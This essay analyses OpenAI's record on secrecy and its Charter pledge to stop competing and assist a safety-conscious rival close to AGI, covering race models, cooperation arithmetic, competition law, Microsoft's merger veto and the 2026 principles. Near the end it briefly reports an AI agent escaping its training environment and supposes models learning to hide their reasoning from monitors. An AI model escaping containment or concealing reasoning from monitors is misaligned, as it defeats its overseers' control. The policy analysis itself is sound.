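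Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish unfavorable findings about AI's economic effects, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff in response that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that because it also put AI into the world, people expected it to build solutions and take responsibility for outcomes. OpenAI said it had widened the team's work and hired its first chief economist.

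If Wired's sources are right, this is the clearest case of secrecy that the Charter's reasons cannot explain. A study finding that AI destroys jobs would not help a hacker and would be of little help to a rival laboratory, but it might embarrass OpenAI or encourage regulation. However, the account rests largely on anonymous sources, and a company can have good reasons to reject a weak study, even if its authors dislike those reasons.

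In October 2026 the question extended beyond publications to what staff said in conversation. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

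Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing what information was involved. Even on OpenAI's account, the case shows that the company strictly distinguishes safety findings it has approved for sharing from what its researchers tell evaluators informally. The assessors' agreements a month later made the same distinction. NPR reported that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, although assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

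### Safety, competition and commerce as causes

The main decisions can be set side by side.

| Decision | What OpenAI disclosed | What it withheld | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Paper and smallest model at once; all weights by November | Larger models for up to nine months; most of the training data | Misuse |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Paper; paid access | Weights | Revenue, the cost of running the model, control of misuse |
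| GPT-4, 2023 | Test results, system card, paid access | Weights, size, computing, data and training method | Competition and safety |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | Weights and safety tests | Training data and much of the method | For releasing: no "High" risk found |
| Perplexity figures, 2026 | Scores from GPT-3.5 to an unreleased model | The internal code used as test text | For releasing: shared safety limits matter more than helping competitors |

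OpenAI's reasons for publishing less changed as its business grew. It mentioned only misuse in 2019, added revenue in 2020 and put competition first in 2023. This suggests that commerce became more important, but it does not show that safety became less important, because the models were also becoming more dangerous. Both motives would have given OpenAI reason to grow more secretive in these years.

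Competition gave OpenAI a reason to hide GPT-4's design, which rivals did not have, and a reason to release gpt-oss, because rivals were already giving away similar models. A purely commercial company would do both, but so might a company concerned with misuse, since withholding a model protects nobody once equally good ones are freely available.

The motives are easiest to tell apart when they would lead to different decisions. If OpenAI withheld GPT-4's details mainly for fear of misuse, it had much less reason to do so by August 2025, when it released the weights of a model that reasoned better than GPT-4. It still did not publish GPT-4's details. They may have revealed something about its newer models, which would be a reason to withhold them, whether to protect its commercial position or out of concern about a race.

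The reported limits on economic research more plainly suggest commercial or political interest. The perplexity figures are the best evidence of a safety motive, because OpenAI accepted a modest competitive disadvantage and gave safety as the reason. OpenAI also stood to gain, because limits based on this measure would bind its rivals too if every laboratory agreed to them.

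## How the assist pledge would work

Pachocki's shared safety limits would apply to every laboratory, while the Charter's two-sentence assist pledge addresses the same fear of a careless race by removing only OpenAI from it. To carry out the pledge, someone would have to judge that a rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious, and someone would have to estimate how likely that rival is to build AGI soon. If the estimate met the triggering condition, OpenAI would stop competing with the rival and negotiate an agreement on how to help it.

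### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical model of the kind of race OpenAI feared. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a **capability**, c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a **safety level**, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

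**Enmity** (e) is how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins as long as the AI works, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The **lead** (Δ) is the difference in capability between the top team and the next.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and it then has roughly that chance of a success worth 1. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower values that outcome at s(1 − e). The follower therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as

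s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants its AI to work, so it takes as many precautions as it can without giving the follower a reason to overtake:

leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and Δ/e.

This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' result for teams with open information. They suggest that real teams might reach it gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the other's cuts.

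With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25, and the winning AI causes a disaster three times out of four. If enmity is 0.2 and the lead is unchanged, the leader's safety is 1. It is also 1 if the follower credibly stops competing, whatever the lead and the enmity, because nobody is left to overtake the leader. Nobody has measured the enmity between real laboratories, and the model assumes that a single winner decides everything, so these figures show only whether each factor raises or lowers safety.

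### What a promise to stand down is worth

The same arithmetic gives the follower's prospects, on the scale where its own success is worth 1.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety in a race | Follower's prospects in a race | If the follower stands down | If it promises to, but secretly races |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

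When the lead is smaller than the enmity, both teams do better if the follower stands down. With a lead of 0.05 and enmity of 0.2, the follower's prospects rise from 0.20 to 0.80, and the leader's rise from 0.25 to 1. But once the leader has stopped racing, the follower could do better still by breaking its pledge and overtaking with a safety level just under 0.95, which it would prefer to the 0.80 it gets from the leader's success.

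OpenAI would be tempted to break the pledge whenever a rival's lead is smaller than the enmity between the projects, which is also the only situation in which the pledge makes the leading rival more careful. But a leader would be unwise to take more precautions because of a pledge it cannot check, and OpenAI gave rivals no way to check this one.

### Rivals that OpenAI trusts

The pledge covers only rivals whose aims OpenAI trusts, so it would not address the greater danger of a race with rivals it distrusts, where the pressure to race is stronger. If each of two teams is equally likely to have any capability from 0 to 1, the formula in *Racing to the Precipice* gives a chance of disaster of about 59 percent when enmity is 0.8 and about 19 percent when it is 0.2.

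OpenAI had a decent reason for the restriction, since helping a project with bad aims could be worse than racing it. At enmity 1, the follower gains nothing from the leader's success. But friendly rivals can also be dangerous when they are nearly level. With a lead of 0.05 and enmity of 0.2, the leader's safety falls to 0.25, the same as for hostile rivals four times as far apart.

OpenAI could also trust a rival's aims and still have high enmity toward it, in the model's sense. Its leaders might believe that a competitor's AGI would be good for humanity and still hate to lose the credit, and its investors would hate to lose the money. The pledge could do the most good when the competitor is one that OpenAI trusts but has strong commercial reasons to beat.

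Other competitors limit what OpenAI could achieve by withdrawing. Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.90, OpenAI has 0.85 and another laboratory has 0.80, with enmity of 0.2 between all of them. If OpenAI withdraws, the leader's margin over its nearest competitor grows from 0.05 to 0.10, and its safety rises from 0.25 to only 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their reasoning extends to a case where the remaining laboratory is hostile, with enmity of 0.8. The leader's safety would then be 0.125 whether or not OpenAI withdrew, and OpenAI could raise it only by making the leader more capable. Raising the leader's capability by 0.10 would double its safety to 0.25, so the promise to assist matters as much as the promise to stop competing.

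### Cooperating without standing down

Three OpenAI researchers placed the pledge within a wider case for cooperation. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe a collective action problem: every company would be better off if all of them were careful, but each expects to gain by cutting corners. In their analysis, a company should be careful if

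p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d,

where p is the probability it assigns to its rival being careful. The other letters are what it expects to gain if both are careful (a), if it alone is careful (b), if it alone is careless (c) and if both are careless (d).

If those values are 8, 0, 6 and 3, the company should be careful only when it is more than 60 percent confident that its rival will be careful too. If b rises from 0 to 2, so that being careful alone is less damaging, the required confidence drops to about 33 percent. A pledge like OpenAI's could raise b, because a careful company has less to lose if its closest competitor will not overtake it. Askell and colleagues cite the pledge as one response to close races, in which each company has more to gain by exploiting the other's caution.

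They also warn that cooperation does not mean an end to competition, since companies can all maintain a minimum of safety work and compete on everything else. Most of their recommendations are of this milder kind, such as joint research on safety and more openness to oversight. OpenAI has since acted on some of them. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told a Washington briefing that the company had been working with its two main competitors for several weeks.

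The pledge is a much larger sacrifice, and the general case for cooperation does not show that it is necessary. The pledge makes most sense at the end of a race. Companies that deal with one another for years can punish carelessness later, but they may lose that chance if the first AGI gives its owner an overwhelming advantage. Askell and colleagues considered the idea of a definite end to the race speculative, and thought that companies might instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead. In that kind of race, OpenAI would have no obvious time to withdraw or rejoin.

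### Judging the rival

OpenAI did not say who would decide whether a rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious. The board, the chief executive, the researchers or a panel of outsiders could decide, and they might well disagree. A researcher might be satisfied with a rival's safety tests while a director worried about its owners, or about a government that could take over its work. The charter's word "project" is broad enough to include a government programme or a group of universities.

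Public statements would be poor evidence. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes statements of good intent from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind that hardly distinguish one company from another. A rival's conduct would be more informative. Askell and colleagues say responsible development includes being willing to abandon a project that fails a high standard of safety, or to delay a release until the developer has established that it poses no risk to the public. An assessor could check whether a rival had ever done either even though it hurt the rival's own interests.

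OpenAI would also be judging its own case, since it would have to give up its central project if it found a rival worthy. This bias need not be cynical. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that each laboratory might believe itself more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. An outside panel would help. OpenAI later accepted one for declarations of AGI under its Microsoft contract, but the Charter doesn't provide one for the pledge.

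### Estimating its chances

The example of a triggering condition, a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years, is the most precise part of the pledge, but "success" could mean building AGI or building it safely. A rival with a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years, but only a 40 percent chance of building one it can control, would meet the condition on the first reading but not the second.

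The estimate also depends on whether OpenAI helps. Suppose a rival has a 45 percent chance on its own and 60 percent with OpenAI's staff and computers. OpenAI did not specify which figure counts. It also did not say how to combine the views of forecasters who disagree, as they usually do about AGI. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, considers it premature to worry that OpenAI might shift the goalposts, because "no goalposts exist". That is a little harsh, since the Charter does give a probability and a deadline, but a rival could not use them to prove that OpenAI owed it help.

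It would be hard to tell how close a rival was to AGI, because the best evidence lies in a laboratory's unreleased models and unpublished methods. The Charter's publishing forecast implied that OpenAI would reveal less about its own models and methods over time. If other laboratories did the same, they would know less about one another's progress as they neared AGI, when OpenAI would most need that knowledge to apply the pledge.

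More disclosure can also increase the risk of disaster. In the two-team example with enmity of 0.8, the chance of disaster is about 59 percent if both capabilities are public but 38 percent if neither team knows even its own. With enmity of 0.2, the figures are 19 percent and zero. Armstrong and colleagues found that complete ignorance was always the safest of the three arrangements they studied, because a team that does not know it has a close rival has less reason to cut corners. Askell and colleagues recommend openness as a way to build trust, but mainly about intentions, plans and precautions. A laboratory could publish those without revealing how capable its best model is, which OpenAI would need to know to apply the triggering condition.

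### When two laboratories are level

The words "before we do" could mean that the rival comes close to AGI before OpenAI comes close, or that it comes close before OpenAI has built AGI. If OpenAI came close first and had a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years, while a trusted rival had a 55 percent chance, OpenAI could carry on under the first, narrower reading. Under the second, it would have to stop and help a project slightly behind its own.

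The narrower reading is more natural, but it leaves out the most dangerous case, in which two teams are exactly level. Their lead is then zero, and the model gives a safety level of zero for any enmity at all. Neither team has come close "before" the other, so the pledge would not require OpenAI to do anything.

Other laboratories might make the same pledge. If each of two laboratories concluded that the other was ahead, both could stop, and neither would have a project to assist. They would presumably notice and talk, but a less careful competitor could gain ground in the meantime. OpenAI might also find that two trusted rivals met the condition at the same time. Helping one could intensify the race between them.

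The laboratories could avoid most of these problems by agreeing on a rule in advance. For example, they could let an outside panel choose the leader, or merge if the panel could not tell which was ahead. But competition authorities would probably oppose such a rule, because it would require competitors to agree on who leaves the market and when.

### Stopping and assisting

OpenAI did not define "stop competing" either. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) lists several ways a laboratory could do it without dealing with the leader, including slowing its research, moving researchers to safety or applied work, and putting staff on leave or dismissing them. The choice matters because dismissed researchers, unlike those moved to safety work, could soon join a reckless competitor. It is also unclear whether OpenAI could keep selling existing products. A chatbot business does not necessarily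 bring AGI closer, but it takes customers and revenue from the project that OpenAI has promised to help.

Assistance could mean staff, computing power, research or money. Felstead's longer paper lists forms of collaboration that would fit the pledge, including testing each other's models, reporting accidents, pooling computers and developing models together. OpenAI and Anthropic tried the mildest of these in 2025, when they tested each other's models for safety, but only ones already released.

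Each kind of help could make a project faster or safer. A rival could use borrowed computers to finish a month earlier or to run another month of tests. OpenAI's unpublished research might contain a better way of controlling AI, or just a cheaper way of training it. A useful agreement would therefore have to specify what the help is for. It would also have to settle who owns the results, whether OpenAI gets any say over safety, and how both sides protect secrets once their engineers work together.

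The leader would have to agree to all this, and it might refuse to admit a competitor's engineers if it suspected they would take its methods back to OpenAI. In that case, OpenAI would have kept its promise to stop competing, but it could hardly assist an unwilling project. The Charter also has no exit clause, so it is unclear whether OpenAI could start competing again if, for example, the rival's chances of success fell to 20 percent or new owners dropped its precautions.

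### European competition law

The pledge could conflict with competition law, which is meant to stop rivals from agreeing not to compete. Hua and Belfield, researchers at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, analysed what they call the "Assist Clause" under Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits companies from making agreements that restrict competition. Article 101 can apply to an American company with European customers, and fines can be as high as 10 percent of worldwide turnover.

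The Charter on its own is probably lawful, because Article 101 applies to agreements and OpenAI made its promise alone. That could change if other laboratories published matching pledges. In a 2016 case about container shipping, the European Commission took the preliminary view that companies could breach Article 101 by announcing future price rises in public, even without direct contact. An understanding among laboratories to adopt such pledges could break the law even if none of them acted on it. Hua and Belfield therefore advised OpenAI not to contact competitors to persuade them to make similar pledges. This is sound legal advice, but it discourages the mutual promises that would do most to reduce the pressure to race.

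OpenAI could stop competing without making an agreement, as long as it did not discuss the timing or method with the leader, but joint research would require one. Under the EU rules Hua and Belfield examined, companies could jointly develop a wholly new product and remain exempt until seven years after it reached the market, provided they did not limit output or eliminate competition in innovation. If AGI grew out of existing products, the partners' combined share of the existing markets could not exceed 25 percent, which a leading laboratory might well exceed. The EU adopted a newer regulation on joint research in 2023, so OpenAI's lawyers would have to recheck these details.

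Without that exemption, regulators would worry most if both partners could have built the product alone, were close to launching it and had few other serious competitors. The pledge would take effect in roughly those circumstances, because OpenAI would assist a rival only when that rival would probably succeed within about two years. Hua and Belfield recommend cooperating as early as possible, but the Charter's example of a triggering condition rules that out.

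The partners could still defend their agreement by proving that it brought benefits, that no less restrictive arrangement would have achieved them, that consumers received a fair share, and that competition survived. The benefits would be hard to prove because competition authorities generally believe that racing gives consumers better products, and OpenAI would have to produce evidence that this race made products more dangerous. Savings from shared computers would be easier to document, but they are not the purpose of the pledge.

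The last condition creates what Hua and Belfield call a catch-22. The more competitors remain in the race, the more likely the agreement is to be lawful, but the less it slows the race. They suggest that enough laboratories cooperate to reduce the pressure while some viable competitors remain. They also suggest that OpenAI move its researchers to safety work instead of closing its laboratory. Gathering evidence for the triggering condition also carries some risk, because competitors may not freely exchange details of their research.

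### American competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they condemn some kinds, such as price-fixing, without considering any justification. O'Keefe (2021) writes in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* that courts usually treat an agreement between competitors not to produce something as they treat price-fixing, although the Supreme Court has sometimes been more lenient toward professional standards.

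Felstead applied this law to the pledge's wording. If OpenAI had promised only to stop competing, a court might have seen that as OpenAI's own decision. The promise to "start assisting" implies that the rival consents, and the "case-by-case agreements" make this nearly explicit. A court could then treat the arrangement as a deal to limit output. A federal law on joint research offers some protection, including lower damages, but not for agreements that restrict output.

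OpenAI could argue that it acted for safety, but the Supreme Court has rejected a similar defence. An engineers' association claimed that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from the dangers of price competition, and the Court called this an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic where the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people outside the deal. A company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by state attorneys general, which a friendly federal government could not stop.

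This legal uncertainty became a political dispute in 2026. AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics suspect that established companies want protection from newcomers. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity, Law360 reported in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests.

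The exemption they sought might not cover the assist pledge anyway. In a coordinated slowdown, the participants hold back but remain competitors. Under the pledge, one laboratory would stop competing and use its resources to help another, which could leave the market with a single dominant company. If OpenAI merged with the other laboratory, it would also have to comply with the separate rules on mergers.

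## What became of the assist pledge

A little over a year after publishing the Charter, OpenAI reportedly gave Microsoft, its new investor, the power to block any merger. That power would have let Microsoft stop a merger with a rival before competition lawyers could object.

### Microsoft's veto

OpenAI announced Microsoft's investment on 22 July 2019. In the announcement, which Willison quotes, OpenAI said that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs but would change its focus. OpenAI said it would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them.

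The New Yorker described the negotiations in an April 2026 investigation, and Mowshowitz reproduces the passage in *OpenAI #16*. Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, and Altman agreed to the first, which was to preserve the "merge-and-assist clause". In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled.

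By this account, Altman at first denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud to him and then made another colleague confirm that it was there. The magazine reports that Altman does not remember this.

Amodei left in 2020 to found Anthropic and now competes with Altman, so he has a reason to tell the story this way. Tech Brew also reports the veto, but only by summarizing the same article. The claim that the provision existed is still fairly strong, because both companies have the contract and could disprove it if it were false, and Altman's reported response concerns the argument with Amodei, not what the contract said. The details of that argument depend much more on Amodei's notes and memory.

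The Charter never mentions a merger, so "eighty per cent" is an exaggeration if it refers to the Charter's text. Even with the veto in place, OpenAI could have stopped competing, lent a rival its researchers or shared its unpublished methods. But a merger is the hardest form of help to reverse, because a laboratory that has merged with its rival cannot easily start competing again. OpenAI's March 2019 draft announcement of OpenAI LP had also described the pledge as a willingness to merge, even at its investors' expense, yet three months later an investor could apparently block a merger.

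Neither Mowshowitz nor Tech Brew reports whether the veto survived the later renegotiations between the two companies.

### The restatement of February 2023

OpenAI continued to cite the pledge as a reason to trust the company. In February 2023, three months after releasing ChatGPT, it published Altman's essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Altman listed three features of OpenAI's structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome: the cap on investors' returns, the nonprofit's control, and a clause in the Charter about "assisting other organizations to advance safety" instead of racing with them late in the development of AGI.

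This is a looser promise than the one in the Charter. Altman left out the two-year example and the words "stop competing", and the help he described was for safety. A laboratory that gave a competitor its best safety tests while working as hard as ever on its own AGI could claim to be following the essay, but it would be breaking the Charter's pledge. The difference may be accidental, since Altman was summarising the Charter in half a sentence. He did not mention Microsoft's veto, although Microsoft had announced a further multibillion-dollar investment the month before.

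Altman also wrote in the essay that it might become important for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. This was an early version of what OpenAI proposed in 2026.

### The approach to Anthropic

OpenAI came closest to merging with a rival nine months later, for a different reason. After the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it approached Amodei about combining OpenAI with Anthropic. Palazzolo reported in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that the offer was part of an effort to persuade Amodei to replace Altman as chief executive, and that the idea did not get far.

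Sutskever, who was on the board, described the talks under oath in October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit. According to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" about a merger. Marketing AI Institute reports that Sutskever blamed "practical obstacles" for the collapse of the talks and said the other directors had been much more supportive of the idea than he was. He also named the director Helen Toner as the person who suggested it. Toner quickly disputed this on social media. The institute guesses that the obstacles were the two companies' agreements with their investors. If so, Microsoft's veto could have been one of them, but nobody involved has said so.

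Nobody involved is known to have cited the pledge either. Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in 2026, but Fortune (2026) does not report either of them mentioning it.

The pledge would not have covered the merger with Anthropic that OpenAI's directors considered in November 2023. It applies when a value-aligned, safety-conscious rival comes close to AGI before OpenAI does. The directors may well have thought Anthropic was value-aligned and safety-conscious, but OpenAI had the stronger models. They needed a chief executive, and the merger would have put the leading laboratory under the management of a smaller competitor.

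One exchange from that week does follow the Charter's reasoning. OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. According to *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Toner answered that it would be consistent. The Charter's preamble supports her in principle, since OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build beneficial AGI. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that his answer at the time was "definitely" no.

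The deposition also illustrates how hard it would be for OpenAI's directors to judge a competitor fairly. Sutskever recalled that an article Toner published in October 2023 criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. He thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing her from the board. Just before raising the article, OpenAI's lawyer asked about Toner's past association with the funder Open Philanthropy and about Holden Karnofsky, who was also linked to it and is married to Amodei's sister. A director who concluded that OpenAI should stand down for Anthropic could expect the same questions about her motives.

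### The argument that a rival had met the condition

In March 2026 critics of OpenAI argued that the pledge already applied. Altman was predicting AGI, or something beyond it, within about two years, and public rankings placed rivals' models above OpenAI's. The critics concluded that a rival had come close to AGI before OpenAI did, as the Charter's example of a triggering condition requires, and that OpenAI should stop competing with that rival and help it.

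The New Yorker made a milder version of this argument the following month. It quoted Altman's June 2025 blog post, *The Gentle Singularity*: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the magazine suggested that a takeoff arguably met the Charter's condition for cooperating with rivals instead of racing them.

Altman's remarks are weak evidence for a better-than-even chance. "The takeoff has started" contains no date or probability. In February 2026 he was more specific, telling a summit in Delhi that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, but "might" is compatible with odds well below even. He also runs a company that has to raise enormous sums, and predicting short timelines helps with fundraising.

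Better evidence appeared on 25 November, when Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The start of 2028 was about thirteen months away, well within the Charter's two years. But Legg's standard is lower, because a minimal AGI can do the kinds of mental work that people typically can, while the Charter's AGI has to outperform people at most economically valuable work.

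Legg was also estimating the chance that anybody would succeed, while the Charter's example concerns one particular project. Suppose there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of three leading laboratories builds AGI in time. If only one of them could succeed, their chances might be 25, 22 and 18 percent, and none would have the better-than-even chance in the Charter's example. But the example requires "success" within two years, not being first, so more than one laboratory can succeed. Laboratories tend to match one another's results within months, and if all three usually succeed or fail together, each might have a 55 or 60 percent chance. Several laboratories, probably including OpenAI, could then meet the condition at once.

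The claim that a rival is ahead grew weaker during 2026. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Later that month, the research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied Fable 5.2. The best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a one-point lead would equal less than four weeks of progress.

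A ranking also covers only models that companies have released. OpenAI's perplexity figures include a model it has not released, and its competitors presumably have unreleased models too. The pledge concerns how close a laboratory is to AGI, which depends on its unreleased models, computing power and plans for the next two years. Anthropic could be well ahead of or well behind OpenAI in these respects even if their public models perform equally well.

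The argument also depends on the rival deserving help, and the safety reputation of Anthropic, the obvious candidate, was disputed by the end of 2026. On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Over 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

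Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly meant to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its makers intend. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. A six-week delay puts a developer at a serious disadvantage when the best models are about level, and Askell and colleagues would count this kind of conduct in a developer's favour. But the evidence for Anthropic's motive is its chief executive's own essay, published while the company was under attack and preparing to sell shares to the public.

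The critics and Amodei could both be right, because the Charter asks for a project that is "safety-conscious", which is a lower standard than safe. A company that delays a training run to improve its security is conscious of safety, even if the whole enterprise is reckless. OpenAI itself could hardly meet the higher standard, since it reported pausing its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where it was being trained.

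The argument of March 2026 therefore does not show that OpenAI broke its pledge. Nobody had established that any one rival had a better-than-even chance of success, and by November the two leading companies were level on the best public evidence, in which case the pledge arguably requires nothing. But the timing premise is now plausible enough that OpenAI ought to be able to say how close it thinks its rivals are and which of them it would help. It is not known to have published either judgement.

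Hurt feelings and money would make the second judgement especially difficult. Landymore calls Amodei Altman's "arch nemesis", and Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might have arrived more slowly without the intense rivalry between their companies. Amodei had fought to keep the pledge, which was meant to prevent a race, before he founded Anthropic, which did much to intensify that race.

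### What replaced the pledge in "Our principles"

On 26 April 2026, in the same month as the New Yorker's article, Altman published *Our principles*. The five principles are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The document keeps the Charter's mission but contains no definition of AGI and no promise to stop competing with anyone.

The nearest equivalent to the pledge is a sentence under resilience, in which Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to make sure serious alignment, safety or societal problems are sufficiently solved "before proceeding further with our work".

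Under the Charter, OpenAI would stop because a trusted rival was about to succeed, whereas the new sentence would have it stop until a problem was solved, whoever was ahead. If Anthropic and OpenAI both found that their models had learned to hide their reasoning from monitors, the pledge would not apply because neither company would be ahead, but Altman expects a joint pause for this sort of problem. He also does not limit cooperation to value-aligned projects, so OpenAI could work with competitors it distrusts, which the pledge never covered.

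The new sentence is weaker than the pledge in one way, because "We expect there will be periods" is a forecast, like the Charter's sentence on publishing, while the pledge was a commitment. If OpenAI never pauses for anyone, it can say that the expected period has not arrived.

Altman's remarks on GPT-2 help to explain the change. He writes that the fear of releasing its weights was "obviously in retrospect" misplaced, but that it led OpenAI to iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successive models and letting society adapt to each one. He calls this one of the most important things the company has learned, though he says OpenAI must also make its systems safe. A pledge to stand down in the last two years of a race makes sense if the race has a finish and a mistake there is permanent. Someone who expects AI to improve through many levels, with time at each to find out what goes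 wrong, has more reason to favor iterative deployment and less use for such a pledge.

Altman also has a stronger reason than in 2018 to want many competitors. He writes that power can either be held by a few companies that control superintelligence or be spread among people in general, and that OpenAI wants "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible. He and Musk said something similar at OpenAI's launch in 2015. If OpenAI stood down for a rival, one fewer company would control superintelligence.

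OpenAI did not withdraw the Charter when it published the principles. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's plans to become an ordinary company, lists the pledge among the commitments that survived the October 2025 restructuring, and 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* describes the pledge as still binding. In practice, OpenAI now refers to the newer document. In its policy agenda of 3 June 2026, OpenAI (2026) says its work "is guided by five core principles" and lists Altman's five. According to Tech Brew, insiders had told the New Yorker that the Charter no longer guided the company's behaviour.

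In the same document, Altman promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he does not mention the Charter or say whether the pledge still applies. If it does, OpenAI has two sets of principles that call for different actions at the end of a race. Otherwise, OpenAI has dropped its most unusual commitment without announcing or explaining the change.

### Shared limits instead of standing down

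In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI began to propose rules for every developer. The discussion started among the companies in September, when Amodei published an essay on slowing AI development. He said that government mediation would help and that certain safety conversations would need a narrow exemption from competition law. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation.

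Four consumers sued on 18 September, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI company of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance, and allege an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. Hua and Belfield warned in 2021 that companies might break European law through matching public announcements, and these plaintiffs make a similar claim under American law. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement.

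OpenAI then turned to governments. Reuters' *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026) reported on 22 September that the company wanted the United States to lead in developing international technical standards. The next day Altman addressed the United Nations Security Council. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he asked for common standards for testing what models can do, assessing their risks and keeping people in charge of them, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He said companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control, and that a competitive race did not justify rash decisions. He also said OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and would do so again.

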